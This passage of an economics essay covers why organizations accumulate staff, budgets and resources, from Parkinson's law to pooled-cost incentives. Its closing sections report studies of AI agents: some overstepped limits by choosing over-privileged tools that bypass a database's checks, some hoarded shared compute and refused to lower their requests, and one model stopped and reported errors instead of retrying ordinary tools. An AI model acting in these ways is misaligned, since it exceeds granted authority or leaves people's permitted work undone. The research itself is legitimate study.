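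This system of deferred pay can reduce an aging firm's profits even if nobody abuses it. For example, a firm with equal numbers of employees in each of four decades of service might pay an average of $60,000, matching average output. If it stops hiring for ten years, the youngest group disappears and average pay rises to $65,000. After 20 years, it reaches $70,000. Every employee is getting what the firm promised, but its profits fall unless it set money aside in its early years. A young firm has an advantage because most of its staff are still paid less than they produce. In the famous case of General Motors, commitments to workers and retirees outlasted the growth that was supposed to pay for them.

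### Insiders and outsiders

Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower had a less generous view of the pay gap. In *The Insider-Outsider Theory of Employment and Unemployment* (1988) they set out to explain why firms don't replace their staff with unemployed people who would work for less. Their answer is turnover costs. Firing an insider may mean severance pay and legal trouble, and hiring an outsider means advertising, interviews and months of training. An insider can ask for more than an outsider would accept, up to the point where replacement becomes worthwhile:

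*highest insider wage = outsider's wage + turnover cost / expected years in the job*

Suppose an outsider would do the job well for $40,000 a year and stay for four years, but replacing the insider would cost $24,000, or $6,000 for each of those years. The insider can then demand up to $46,000 a year. If the insider would have stayed for $40,000, the extra $6,000 is a rent.

This is close to the calculation in Shleifer and Vishny's railroad example, where pay depends on the gap between the incumbent and the next best person. Staff can also widen that gap without spending anything. Lindbeck and Snower suggested that insiders may refuse to cooperate with newcomers who undercut them, or may make the newcomers' lives unpleasant. If the office's long-serving employees won't show a newcomer how anything works, and the changeover therefore costs $40,000, the highest insider wage rises to $50,000.

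Lazear's theory of deferred pay and insider rent-seeking can both explain high pay for senior staff, but they should differ in how they explain newcomers' pay. In a deferred-pay firm, newcomers accept less than their work is worth because they expect to be repaid later. Where insiders collect rents, newcomers' low pay is the market rate, and the high pay of senior staff leaves the firm worse off. Many workplaces probably have some of both, since an employee who accepted low pay early on may later be able to demand more than the deferred pay they are owed.

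### What gets heavier with age

Neither the railroad model nor the insider-outsider theory says anything about how old the firm is. The link to age comes mostly through growth. The number of senior posts that open up in a year is

*vacancies = senior posts × (share of holders who leave + growth rate of posts)*

If a firm has 100 senior posts and 5 percent of their holders leave each year, it has 15 vacancies a year when it grows by 10 percent, five when it stops growing, and two when it shrinks by 3 percent. As growth slows, people further down wait longer for promotion, although those above them are no greedier than before. Slower growth also adds to the pressure Jensen described to expand into unprofitable areas just to create posts.

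An Italian pension reform provides unusually good evidence that older employees can block their colleagues' promotion simply by staying in their jobs. In 2011 the government unexpectedly tightened the conditions for a public pension, and many employees who had been about to retire had to keep working, for longer in some firms than in others. *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues, 2023) compares colleagues in firms with longer and shorter delays. Where the delays were longer, younger employees' pay grew more slowly and fewer of them won promotions, but only in firms with limited opportunities for promotion. The older employees stayed because the rules had changed, not because they had schemed to keep their posts.

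The reform shows that delayed retirements hurt younger employees, but they don't necessarily hurt the firm, which may benefit a lot from keeping an experienced engineer for two more years. The harm to the firm is more likely to be gradual, as good employees in their thirties get tired of waiting for promotion and leave for firms that are still growing.

There is little evidence that managers become more entrenched as a firm ages. *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) examined 371 large American firms in 1980 and found some evidence that, among older firms, those run by a member of the founding family had a lower Tobin's q. Data from a single year can't show whether family control lowered these firms' value or whether families stayed in charge because nobody wanted to buy a weak company. Governance scores do worsen with age, but profits decline even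 under fairly new chief executives, so old promises and crowded senior ranks are more plausible causes of that decline than an entrenched chief executive.

Most of these models assume that people care about their own pay, post or comfort, and dropping that assumption weakens them more than it weakens the lobbying models. An unselfish executive wouldn't enlarge a railroad to become indispensable or keep a bad plant open to avoid conflict. Insiders would train newcomers, and no firm would need deferred pay to make people work. The structural assumptions would still matter if staff were unselfish: replacing someone costs money, a firm can't recover what it has sunk into equipment, senior posts are limited, and old promises bind. If replacing an incumbent cost $24,000, it would be right to keep them even if a newcomer's work would be worth $5,000 more a year for four years. Over time, an organization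 could fill up with people who are each worth keeping but whom it wouldn't choose if it were starting again.

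## Why administrative staff and budgets grow

Replacement costs help explain why an organization keeps its staff, but not why it keeps adding more. The best-known explanation for that growth began as a joke. In *Parkinson's Law*, Parkinson (1955) argued that the number of officials in a government department is unrelated to the amount of work they have. *The Economist* published the essay the week a royal commission reported on the British civil service.

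### Parkinson's law

The argument has two parts. The first is that "an official wants to multiply subordinates, not rivals." Parkinson imagines an official called A who feels overworked, perhaps only because of middle age. Resigning would mean losing a pension, and sharing the job with a colleague, B, would create a competitor for the next promotion. So A asks for two assistants, C and D, rather than one, because a single assistant would share A's work and come close to being A's equal. When C and D complain of overwork in turn, each gets two assistants, and seven people now do what used to be one person's job.

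Officials also make work for each other. Suppose a letter reaches E, who decides that it belongs to F. F drafts a reply for C, who rewrites it and consults D. D passes it to G, who goes on leave and hands the file to H. All of them work hard and A stays late, but A ends up cutting what the others added and sending the reply that A would have written alone.

The work of consulting colleagues can grow faster than the staff. Among *n* people there are *n(n − 1)/2* pairs who might need to consult each other, or 21 pairs for seven people and 190 for twenty. A hierarchy makes most of these conversations unnecessary, but a document that needs everyone's approval makes many of them necessary again.

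Parkinson's main evidence comes from the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy:

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson divides the 78 percent rise by 14 years to get 5.6 percent a year, but each year's growth starts from a larger staff, so the compound rate is about 4.2 percent. The essay's other example is the Colonial Office, whose staff rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954 while the empire began to break up. Parkinson gives its peacetime growth as 5.24 percent a year before the Second World War and 6.55 percent after it, but the compound rates are 4.9 and 5.5 percent. The essay concludes that staff growth will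 "invariably" be between 5.17 and 6.56 percent, but only one of the three compound rates, 5.5 percent, falls in that range.

Parkinson's essay is satire with real data. Its closing formula adds a number of years to a quantity made from staff numbers and working hours, so it is meaningless. The staff figures show that an administration can grow while the thing it administers shrinks, but they are weaker evidence that the administrative work shrank. Parkinson considers whether aircraft and submarines had made the navy more complicated to run, and replies that the dockyards, which employed the technical staff, added officials only half as fast as head office. That is a fair reply, but the Admiralty may also have been short of staff in 1914. The size of the empire is also a poor measure of the Colonial Office's workload, since a colony preparing for self-government may need more lawyers and more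 letters than one that Britain continued to rule.

### How fast an office grows

Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, turned the idea about subordinates into a model. They divide an office into juniors and promoted officials. Each year a share *γ* of the staff leaves, a share *p* of the juniors wins promotion, and every promotion brings in *r* new juniors. If there are *N* juniors and nobody reaches retirement age, then *γN* leave, *pN* move up and *rpN* arrive, so next year's number is

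*N · (1 − γ − p + rp) = N · [1 − γ + (r − 1)p]*

In a hypothetical office of 100 juniors and 100 promoted officials, 1 percent of staff leave each year, 7 percent of juniors are promoted, and each promotion brings in two new juniors. In the first year, one junior leaves, seven are promoted and fourteen arrive, so there are now 106 juniors. One promoted official leaves and seven join, so there are also 106 promoted officials. The office has grown by 6 percent, and at that rate it doubles in about 12 years.

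If each promotion brings in only one new junior, the number of juniors shrinks by 1 percent a year. The office as a whole still grows, from 200 people to 205 in the first year, because the promoted officials stay on. Without retirement, it would keep growing for about 70 years before starting to shrink. With retirement, which the full model includes, it would start shrinking much sooner.

The number of juniors stays constant when *r = 1 + γ/p*, which in this office means hiring eight juniors for every seven promotions. Whoever approves new posts can therefore stop the growth without blocking any promotions. Klimek and colleagues point out that an organization could measure all three rates, but they did not estimate them for a real one. The model therefore shows what would follow if Parkinson were right but does not test whether he was. It also doesn't require officials to be ambitious, because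 a rule that every manager gets two assistants has the same effect on *r* as a manager who wants them.

Parkinson also believed that committees stop working well at about 20 members. Klimek and colleagues simulated groups in which each member talks to only a few others and changes sides only when a clear majority of them disagree. Larger groups split into factions more often. They also found that, across 197 countries and territories, those with larger cabinets tended to have lower human development and less political stability. But instability could instead lead to larger cabinets, because a shaky government may hand out posts to keep its rivals quiet.

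### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

New staff cost money, and Parkinson never explains why anyone agrees to pay for them. The economist William Niskanen, who had worked as an analyst in the US Department of Defense, tried to explain this in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget because it brings pay, reputation and power and makes the bureau easier to manage. He thought the assumption would also fit officials who want the money for a cause. In his model, the bureau offers the legislature a fixed amount of output for a fixed sum, to take or leave, and the legislature can't tell what the output costs.

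Niskanen developed the theory in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. In the version that Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, restate, *Q* units of output are worth *aQ − bQ²* to the legislature and cost at least *cQ + dQ²* to produce. The best output is the one at which an extra unit is worth exactly what it costs:

*a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ*, so *Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)*

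The bureau wants to go further. It keeps expanding until the total value of its output has fallen to the total cost, because beyond that point the legislature wouldn't pay enough to cover the work:

*aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ²*, so *Q = (a − c) / (b + d)*

This is twice the best output. Suppose a bureau inspects restaurants. *Q* is in thousands of inspections and money is in thousands of dollars, with *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 60 and *d* = 0.

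| Inspections | Value to the legislature | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| 20,000 | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 30,000 | $2.1 million | $1.8 million | $0.3 million |
| 40,000 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $0 |
| 50,000 | $2.5 million | $3.0 million | −$0.5 million |

The bureau carries out 40,000 inspections, and the public would be no worse off without it. The first 20,000 inspections are worth more than they cost, but losses on the rest cancel out that gain. The last thousand, for example, cost $60,000 and are worth only about $21,000. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because every inspector is busy and no inspection costs more than it has to.

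The result changes if inspections cost only $30,000 per thousand. The bureau could then afford more than 50,000, but the legislature places no value on any beyond that number. The bureau therefore stops at 50,000 and gets $2.5 million for work that costs $1.5 million. It can spend the remaining $1 million on something else, such as staff it doesn't need.

Niskanen expected new bureaus to be careful about costs and older ones not to care, which would make waste increase with age, but nothing in his equations depends on age. In his model, an old bureau is wasteful only if demand for its services has grown or its work has become cheaper, and it has kept the surplus.

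### Spare money instead of large budgets

Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* argues that officials should want slack, the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work, rather than a large budget in itself. It compares an official who has $10 million but has to spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms with one who has $1 million and no duties. Most people would prefer the second job, which has more slack.

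Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had made a similar criticism in 1974, as the political scientist David Weimer recounts in an obituary of Niskanen. Niskanen revised the model in 1975 so that officials benefit from both output and slack. Civil service rules prevent them from taking the slack as income, so they take it in other forms, such as not having to keep everyone fully occupied. They also have a reason to hide it, since a legislature that noticed would cut the next budget.

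With the numbers in the table, an official who cared only about slack would choose 20,000 inspections, because the gap between value and cost is largest there. This is also the best output, but the legislature would pay $1.6 million for $1.2 million of work, and the other $400,000 would be slack. An official who also cared about output would choose something between 20,000 and 40,000. The revised model is closer to the usual complaint about administration, which is more often that an office uses too many people for the work it does than that it produces too much.

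### A sponsor that bargains

In Niskanen's model, a passive legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and lets the bureau choose among them. Miller and Moe's model also assumes that the bureau wants a large budget, but a legislative committee makes the final decision and pays a flat price per unit of output.

The outcome then depends on who has to speak first. If the committee first says how much it would buy at each price, the bureau can work out which price brings in the most money. If the committee keeps this to itself and asks the bureau how much it could deliver at each price, the bureau does best to answer truthfully, since it wants the largest output that each price will cover.

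| Cost per thousand inspections | Best output | Niskanen's bureau | Committee reveals its demand | Committee hides its demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| $30,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |

When a thousand inspections cost $30,000 and the committee has revealed its demand, the bureau charges $50,000 per thousand. The committee then buys 25,000 inspections, which is too few for the city but gives the bureau its largest possible budget. If a thousand inspections cost $60,000, the bureau cannot do this, because $50,000 would not cover the work. In the same model, a private contractor who knew the committee's demand would serve the public worse than the bureau. At a cost of $60,000 per thousand, the contractor would charge $80,000 and supply only 10,000 inspections.

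Officials who want the largest possible budget may produce too much, too little or the right amount, depending on how their sponsor deals with them. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, similarly objects that Niskanen's result, that such officials produce too much, holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit. In practice, a sponsor has difficulty hiding its demand from the bureau because last year's budget reveals it. *The sponsor strikes back* suggests that a sponsor could also commit publicly to a lower demand, much as a company does when it announces a hiring freeze.

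A chief executive is usually in a better position than Niskanen's legislature, because head office can ask a department for its price, compare that with an outside supplier's, and buy less. Niskanen's original model is therefore a poor guide to companies, although the point about slack still applies wherever head office can't see how long the work takes.

### Officials who prefer a smaller office

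Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued in 1991 that senior officials care more about what they do all day than about how much money passes through their department. The head of a benefits ministry gains little from a larger budget if the money goes straight to claimants. In his view, senior officials would rather advise ministers on policy than do the routine work of running a large operation. Under this theory, which Dunleavy called bureau-shaping, they will accept a smaller budget and staff if they can move the routine work to someone else.

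In 1988 Britain began moving routine government work into separate bodies called Next Steps agencies, which seemed to fit the theory. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) checked this in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* by interviewing 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four departments. They found that politicians, rather than officials, had played the main part in creating the agencies. Some officials enjoyed management, and the reforms gave senior officials more of it to do. People several grades below them did most of the detailed policy work. Interviews are imperfect evidence about motives, because people may later give better reasons than the ones they had, but these officials were well placed to know how their jobs had changed.

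Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, notes that early theories of self-interested officials predicted opposite failures. Officials who wanted large budgets would supply too much, while those who wanted rents would supply too little, to keep their services scarce. Predicting whether an office will grow therefore requires knowing what its officials want and what their organization lets them keep, not just that they are selfish.

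### Do officials want larger budgets?

The first direct statistical test of Niskanen's theory, published in 1981, used its prediction that demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that a fall in price raises the quantity by a larger percentage. If the cost of a thousand inspections fell by 10 percent, from $60,000 to $54,000, Niskanen's bureau would go from 40,000 inspections to 46,000, and its budget would rise from $2.4 million to almost $2.5 million. Existing research on public services did not support this prediction or the theory's predictions about how many people governments would hire. The result counts mostly against the version of the theory in which the budget only just covers costs. A bureau with money to spare would not expand when its costs fell, because it already gets as much as the legislature will give.

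André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected two decades of research in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), and Weimer describes the record as mixed. One difficulty is that any test has to assume something about how the sponsor oversees the bureau. In a chapter of that volume, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, Kiewiet (1991) cites Borcherding's estimate that rising public demand accounted for only about half of public-sector growth. Olson's interest groups, for example, could have caused some of the rest, so it should not all be attributed to officials.

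Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) compares what officials and the public wanted the government to spend. It uses 1996 and 1997 surveys of the Senior Executive Service, the top career staff of the US government. According to Government Executive (2002), 47 percent of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. The executives were keener than the public to spend more on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid.

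The executives did not noticeably favor their own departments either. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and thought public schools had a better claim to more money. Dolan acknowledged that executives know more than the public about what the government already spends. This could explain why they are more frugal in general, but if they were maximizing budgets, they should still have favored their own programs.

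Surveys of American state governments also show that not all officials want growth. Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight surveys of agency heads between 1964 and 1998. Answers varied widely in every survey, and a substantial share of agency heads wanted no expansion of their own agency or of the state's budget. Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, examined the views of about 9,500 administrators between 1974 and 2008 and found that governors, client groups, budget rules and the state of public finances all influenced whether an administrator wanted no growth. They also warn that officials may ask for more or less than they want.

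The surveys are good evidence that not all officials want larger budgets, but a government can grow even when most of them don't. Suppose a government has ten departments with 100 people each. Three ask for 5 percent more staff every year and get it, while the other seven are content with their size and never ask for less. After 20 years, the three have about 265 people each, and the total has grown from 1,000 to almost 1,500.

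### Does administration shrink when the work does?

A larger organization needs more layers of management, but not necessarily more managers per worker. If each manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need 100 supervisors, ten managers above them and one person at the top, for a total of 111 managers in three layers. With 10,000 workers, there are 1,111 managers in four layers, which is still about 11 for every 100 workers. Reducing the number of people each manager supervises raises this ratio much more. If each manager supervises five people, 1,000 workers need about 250 managers in five layers. A rising share of managers therefore suggests a cause other than growth, such as smaller teams or new offices for specialists.

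Research has found almost every possible relationship between an organization's size and its administrative share. *Tipping the Scales*, by Darnley, Rutherford and Rabovsky, reviews this literature. Some researchers argue that administration grows with the number of people to coordinate, others that a personnel office can serve more employees without growing much itself. A study of British universities between 2003 and 2008 found that the administrative share fell as universities grew, then rose again past a certain size. Combining offices does not always reduce the administrative share, and did not in local governments that shared administrative services.

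Darnley and colleagues also studied 165 American public research universities between 1998 and 2011. As they expected, administration was smaller where Republicans held more seats in the state legislature, but they were surprised to find it larger under Republican governors. This suggests, consistent with Miller and Moe's argument, that the people who control a university's money influence the size of its administration, though not in a simple way. The paper's abstract reports a curved relationship between administration and student results, but its introduction reports no relationship.

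Missouri's public schools may be the closest recent parallel to Parkinson's Admiralty. *Missouri's 21st Century Public School Personnel Boom* (Frank and Koedel) reports that since 2000 the number of students has fallen by 4 percent, while the number of teachers has risen by 13 percent and the number of administrators by 35 percent. There are now about 40 percent more administrators per student. Staff numbers outpaced student numbers in about 85 percent of districts, so a few badly run cities can't be responsible. The report was published by the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank. Its totals don't show what the new administrators do. Some may be meeting federal reporting requirements, in which case their work has grown even though the number of students has not.

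For companies, the best evidence concerns overhead, which accountants call selling, general and administrative costs. Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs “Sticky”?*, followed 7,629 American firms between 1979 and 1998. Overhead rose 0.55 percent for each 1 percent rise in sales but fell only 0.35 percent for each 1 percent drop. At these rates, a firm whose sales fell 10 percent one year and fully recovered the next would end up with about 2 percent more overhead than it started with. If that happened in every recession, an old firm would have extra overhead left over from several of them.

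However, part of the difference disappears the following year, and the difference is smaller for changes measured over several years. Many firms seem to wait to see whether a fall in sales will last. If dismissing a clerk and later hiring another would cost $24,000, and an idle clerk costs $4,000 a month, keeping the clerk is cheaper if the work will return within six months. Consistent with this, Anderson and colleagues found that overhead fell more slowly in firms that employed more people for a given volume of sales, and more readily when sales had already dropped the year before.

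There is also evidence that managers' self-interest plays a part. Chen, Lu and Sougiannis (2012), in *The Agency Problem, Corporate Governance, and the Asymmetrical Behavior*, studied large American companies between 1996 and 2005. Overhead was slower to fall where managers had stronger reasons to build empires, which they measured by free cash flow and by the chief executive's tenure, time horizon and pay. The link was weaker in firms with strong governance and stronger in mature firms. This is what we would expect from Jensen's argument about spare cash. But a company with plenty of cash can also better afford to wait out a bad year, so free cash flow is an ambiguous sign of empire-building.

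The average may also hide large differences between industries. *Additional Evidence on the Sticky Behavior of Costs* (2016) notes that single-industry studies have found little or no such pattern. Overhead includes salespeople and advertising, so even a clear pattern would not show that administrators in particular are hard to cut.

Parkinson's explanation depends on a motive, that officials want subordinates and fear rivals, and on a structure in which someone approves the posts and officials create work for one another. The Klimek model requires only that promotions bring in new juniors, whether through ambition or by rule. Niskanen's model assumes that officials want a larger budget or, in the revised version, spare money within it, that only the bureau knows its costs, and that its sponsor bargains badly. Dunleavy's model assumes that senior officials prefer policy work and that the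 structure lets them hand the rest to someone else. Officials without self-interest would not hide spare money, pass on dull work or ask for assistants to gain status. But they would still have to read each other's drafts, a rule granting every manager two assistants would still make the office grow, and a sensible firm would still hesitate to dismiss people it might need again next year.

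## How unselfish units can still claim too many resources

An official with no interest in pay or status may still want a larger budget because the work seems important. The economist Anthony Downs described such people in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) and at greater length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He divided officials into five types. Climbers want power, income and prestige, and conservers want security and convenience. The other three combine self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, as Billy Mitchell was to military airplanes. Advocates are loyal to an organization or a part of one, such as a university's economics department, and statesmen are loyal to society as a whole.

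According to Downs, advocates judge proposals from inside their own organization impartially but support the organization fiercely against outsiders. The head of a hospital's cancer ward might divide beds fairly among the ward's doctors but fight the children's ward for every nurse. Loyalty to one's own unit is enough to produce excessive claims, although Downs didn't think such people were selfless, since zealots, advocates and statesmen all enjoy power too.

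### Ten departments and one bill

Suppose a firm has ten departments, and each cares only about its own task. A department that spends *x* thousand dollars does work worth 100 · ln(*x*) thousand dollars, so every doubling of its spending adds about $69,000 of value. The departments judge this value correctly, and nobody keeps any of the money for themselves. The firm adds up all the spending and charges each department a tenth of the total.

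For the firm, the best budget is the one at which the last thousand dollars adds exactly a thousand dollars of value:

*100/x = 1*, so *x = 100*

A department pays only a tenth of what it spends, so it wants to go on until the last thousand dollars adds just a hundred dollars of value:

*100/x = 1/10*, so *x = 1,000*

Each department therefore asks for $1 million when $100,000 would be best. If the firm agrees, each department's extra $900,000 produces only about $230,000 of extra value, and the firm loses about $6.7 million overall. Every department is also worse off, because each pays for the others' excess. But a department that went back to $100,000 on its own would lose about $230,000 of value and save only $90,000 in charges.

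The problem gets worse as the number of departments grows, because each then pays a smaller share of its own spending.

| Departments | Each asks for | Total requested | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 20 | $2 million | $40 million | $2 million |

This links the example to age, because a firm that adds departments and closes few of them will face larger requests from every department, including the old ones. Downs expected bureaus to take on more functions as they aged, which would have the same effect if each function had its own office.

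If the departments paid nothing, they would have no reason to stop asking for more. Downs proposed as a law that requests for a free service always rise until they exhaust the capacity of the agency providing it. The agency then discourages requests through means such as long delays and lengthy forms. Some seemingly pointless red tape may therefore be a substitute for a price.

If head office has only $1 million, it could cut every request to a tenth, which divides the money correctly when the departments are identical. But departments that expect the cut will ask for more. If they all ask for the maximum, head office can no longer tell from the requests which department needs the money most.

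### Full prices and shared goals

The excess disappears if each department pays the full cost of its own spending, because *x = 100* is then best for the department too. Charging the full cost doesn't stop zealots from asking for too much, though. A department head who sincerely believes the work is worth three times its real value would ask for $300,000 at full cost, and for $3 million if the firm pooled the costs.

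The excess also disappears if every department wants what is best for the whole firm, because each then takes into account the nine tenths of the cost that falls on the others. Economists call such a firm a team. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams to work out which members should have which information and make which decisions.

Unselfish departments can still claim too much of a shared resource if they don't know one another's needs. Suppose ten departments share a computer available for 1,000 hours a week. Each needs 120 hours in a busy week and 80 in a quiet one, and the two are equally likely. If each department takes what it needs, the total is too high whenever six or more are busy, which happens in about 38 percent of weeks. Each would gladly postpone its least urgent work if it knew the others were busy.

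Downs thought that an organization is easier and cheaper to run when its members share goals, and that bureaus select recruits and promote ideologies to achieve this. Changing existing members' deeper goals is risky and expensive. A company can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in a minute, so a team of AI agents with shared goals should be much easier to create.

### Do most goals call for more resources?

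The ten departments want money because it helps them do their tasks. Some philosophers and computer scientists think agents with almost any goal have the same reason to gather resources. Instrumental resource acquisition means gathering money, staff or power because they are useful for other goals, rather than for their own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the idea mainly to work by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom argued that certain aims, such as staying in existence, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

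In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that an AI system cannot run without computing power. They propose letting AI agents manage companies that own money and computing power, and expect the agents to guard these resources carefully. The ten departments also need resources for their goals, but they do the opposite. Unlike the departments, an agent managing a company's own money has less left for its goals whenever it wastes some.

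Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into a theorem. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

*Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V(s) − R(s)]*

*V(s)* is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onward, and *R(s)* is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't change. *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. The average covers many possible goals, each a different way of assigning rewards to states. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the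 larger of two such numbers.

The theorem covers choices in which one option leads to a copy of everything the other leads to, and to something more. For most goals, the option that leads to more is then better. Suppose a small grant would let a laboratory run one project, while a large grant would let it choose one of three others. If each of the four projects is equally likely to be the most valuable, the large grant is better in three cases out of four.

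This result assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice, which real AI systems don't. Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to trained systems for later work. "Most goals" here means most of the possible ways of assigning rewards, but companies give their agents particular goals, and one that includes saving money could easily be an exception.

Several philosophers doubt that seeking power is useful for most goals. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some aims are useful for most goals but does not count seeking power among them. Thorstad argues that the existing theorems do not prove what their authors claim, and Sharadin is skeptical of this kind of argument in general. Tarsney replies that Gallow and Thorstad mostly show that the claim lacks support, not that it is false. Using a more general model of decisions, Tarsney finds that power, on several definitions,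 is useful for most goals.

But Tarsney also proves that this often predicts little, because many options can't be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, a department might be offered ten more engineers or its own warehouse, and which gives it more power depends on its work. The prediction is stronger for agents that have a good chance of almost absolute power. Few departments get such a chance, so the general argument is less informative about an ordinary budget round than the pooled-cost example is.

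*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also objects that an agent with several goals may not be willing to sacrifice the others to gain power, even if power would help with one of them. For example, an agent that has to finish a project and keep its costs down has a reason to leave some money unspent.

### Tasks with an end

How much an agent wants also depends on whether its task has an end. In the pooled-cost example, more money always produces more value, so only the cost makes a department stop claiming more. An agent that must deliver a single report needs much less, although it may still want a reserve in case of failure.

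Suppose that without any computing time the agent is certain to fail, and that each hour halves the chance of failure. After *k* hours the chance of success is

*1 − (1/2)ᵏ*

If an hour costs 1 percent of what the report is worth, the agent should use six hours. The sixth hour raises the chance of success by 1.6 percentage points, but a seventh would add only 0.8. If the agent bears only a tenth of the cost, it will use nine hours. Pooling the cost therefore increases the hours it claims by half, whereas the departments with open-ended tasks asked for ten times too much.

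An agent given a limited task can still use too many resources. If using more computing time has no downside for the agent, it never has a reason to stop, because another hour always reduces the risk of failure a little. Its instructions can fix this by setting a spending limit or a chance of success that is high enough for it to stop.

### Tests of shared computing budgets

An experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, comes closest to the pooled-cost example. Five AI agents, which produced images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, the server reduced every agent's allocation by the same factor:

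*allocation = request · (20 / total requests)²*

If all five agents request 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one requests 8 while the others request 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2. Under this rule, an agent gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others do, so five agents that cared only about their own work would all request 8 and get 2 each.

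Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. One told each agent to put its own quality first, another to put staying within the server's limit first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The server ran more efficiently under the second and third, but none ended the excess demand, even though the agents saw a report on the allocations and reductions after every round. Some agents consistently refused to lower their requests.

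The excess under the first set of instructions is unsurprising, because the instructions and the formula encouraged it. It is more informative that the excess continued when the instructions put the shared limit first. A common rule was evidently not enough to make these agents act as a team, although they still had their own quality as a second goal. The experiment had only five rounds and three repetitions, so it can't show whether the agents would eventually have learned to share.

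AI models can also use too much of a budget when they have no rivals. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives a model six problems and one shared budget. When the budget was very tight, the most common reason models missed problems they could have solved was that they had used up the budget on the others. With a moderately tight budget and no tools, three of the six models would have done better by dividing the budget equally among the problems. This looks like poor planning, because using too much of the budget on one problem only hurt the model's own results on the rest.

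### Tests of permissions

Researchers have tested excessive permissions more thoroughly than excessive budgets. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three with wider powers. Any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database and bypassing its checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error.

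Six of the models used a more powerful tool before they had tried all the ordinary ones in over 30 percent of the tasks. The rate was 65 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training two other models to refuse harmful requests did little to help, and one of them used the powerful tools more often afterward. Training models specifically to choose ordinary tools worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent.

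The errors made a large difference for two of the three models tested with and without them. The computer scientists Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and added a version without errors for the three smallest. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8 percent of tasks, compared with 70 percent when the ordinary tools failed at first. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 6 and 88 percent. The third small model, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved the same way in both versions.

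The two Qwen models therefore showed little general tendency to seek power. They mostly did so when an ordinary method failed, although retrying the same tool would have worked. This is a mild form of instrumental resource acquisition, because the agents took more authority to finish a task. But each test ended after at most five steps, so the tests can't show whether an agent would keep spare authority for later work.

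Parkinson and colleagues also labeled each tool with its level of power and instructed the models to use as little power as possible. With both the labels and the instruction, one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, completed 51 percent of its tasks without a powerful tool, up from 19 percent. The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Restraint can also leave tasks unfinished. Without instructions about permissions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 8 percent of the tasks, but it completed just 20 percent of them because it usually stopped and reported errors instead of trying again.

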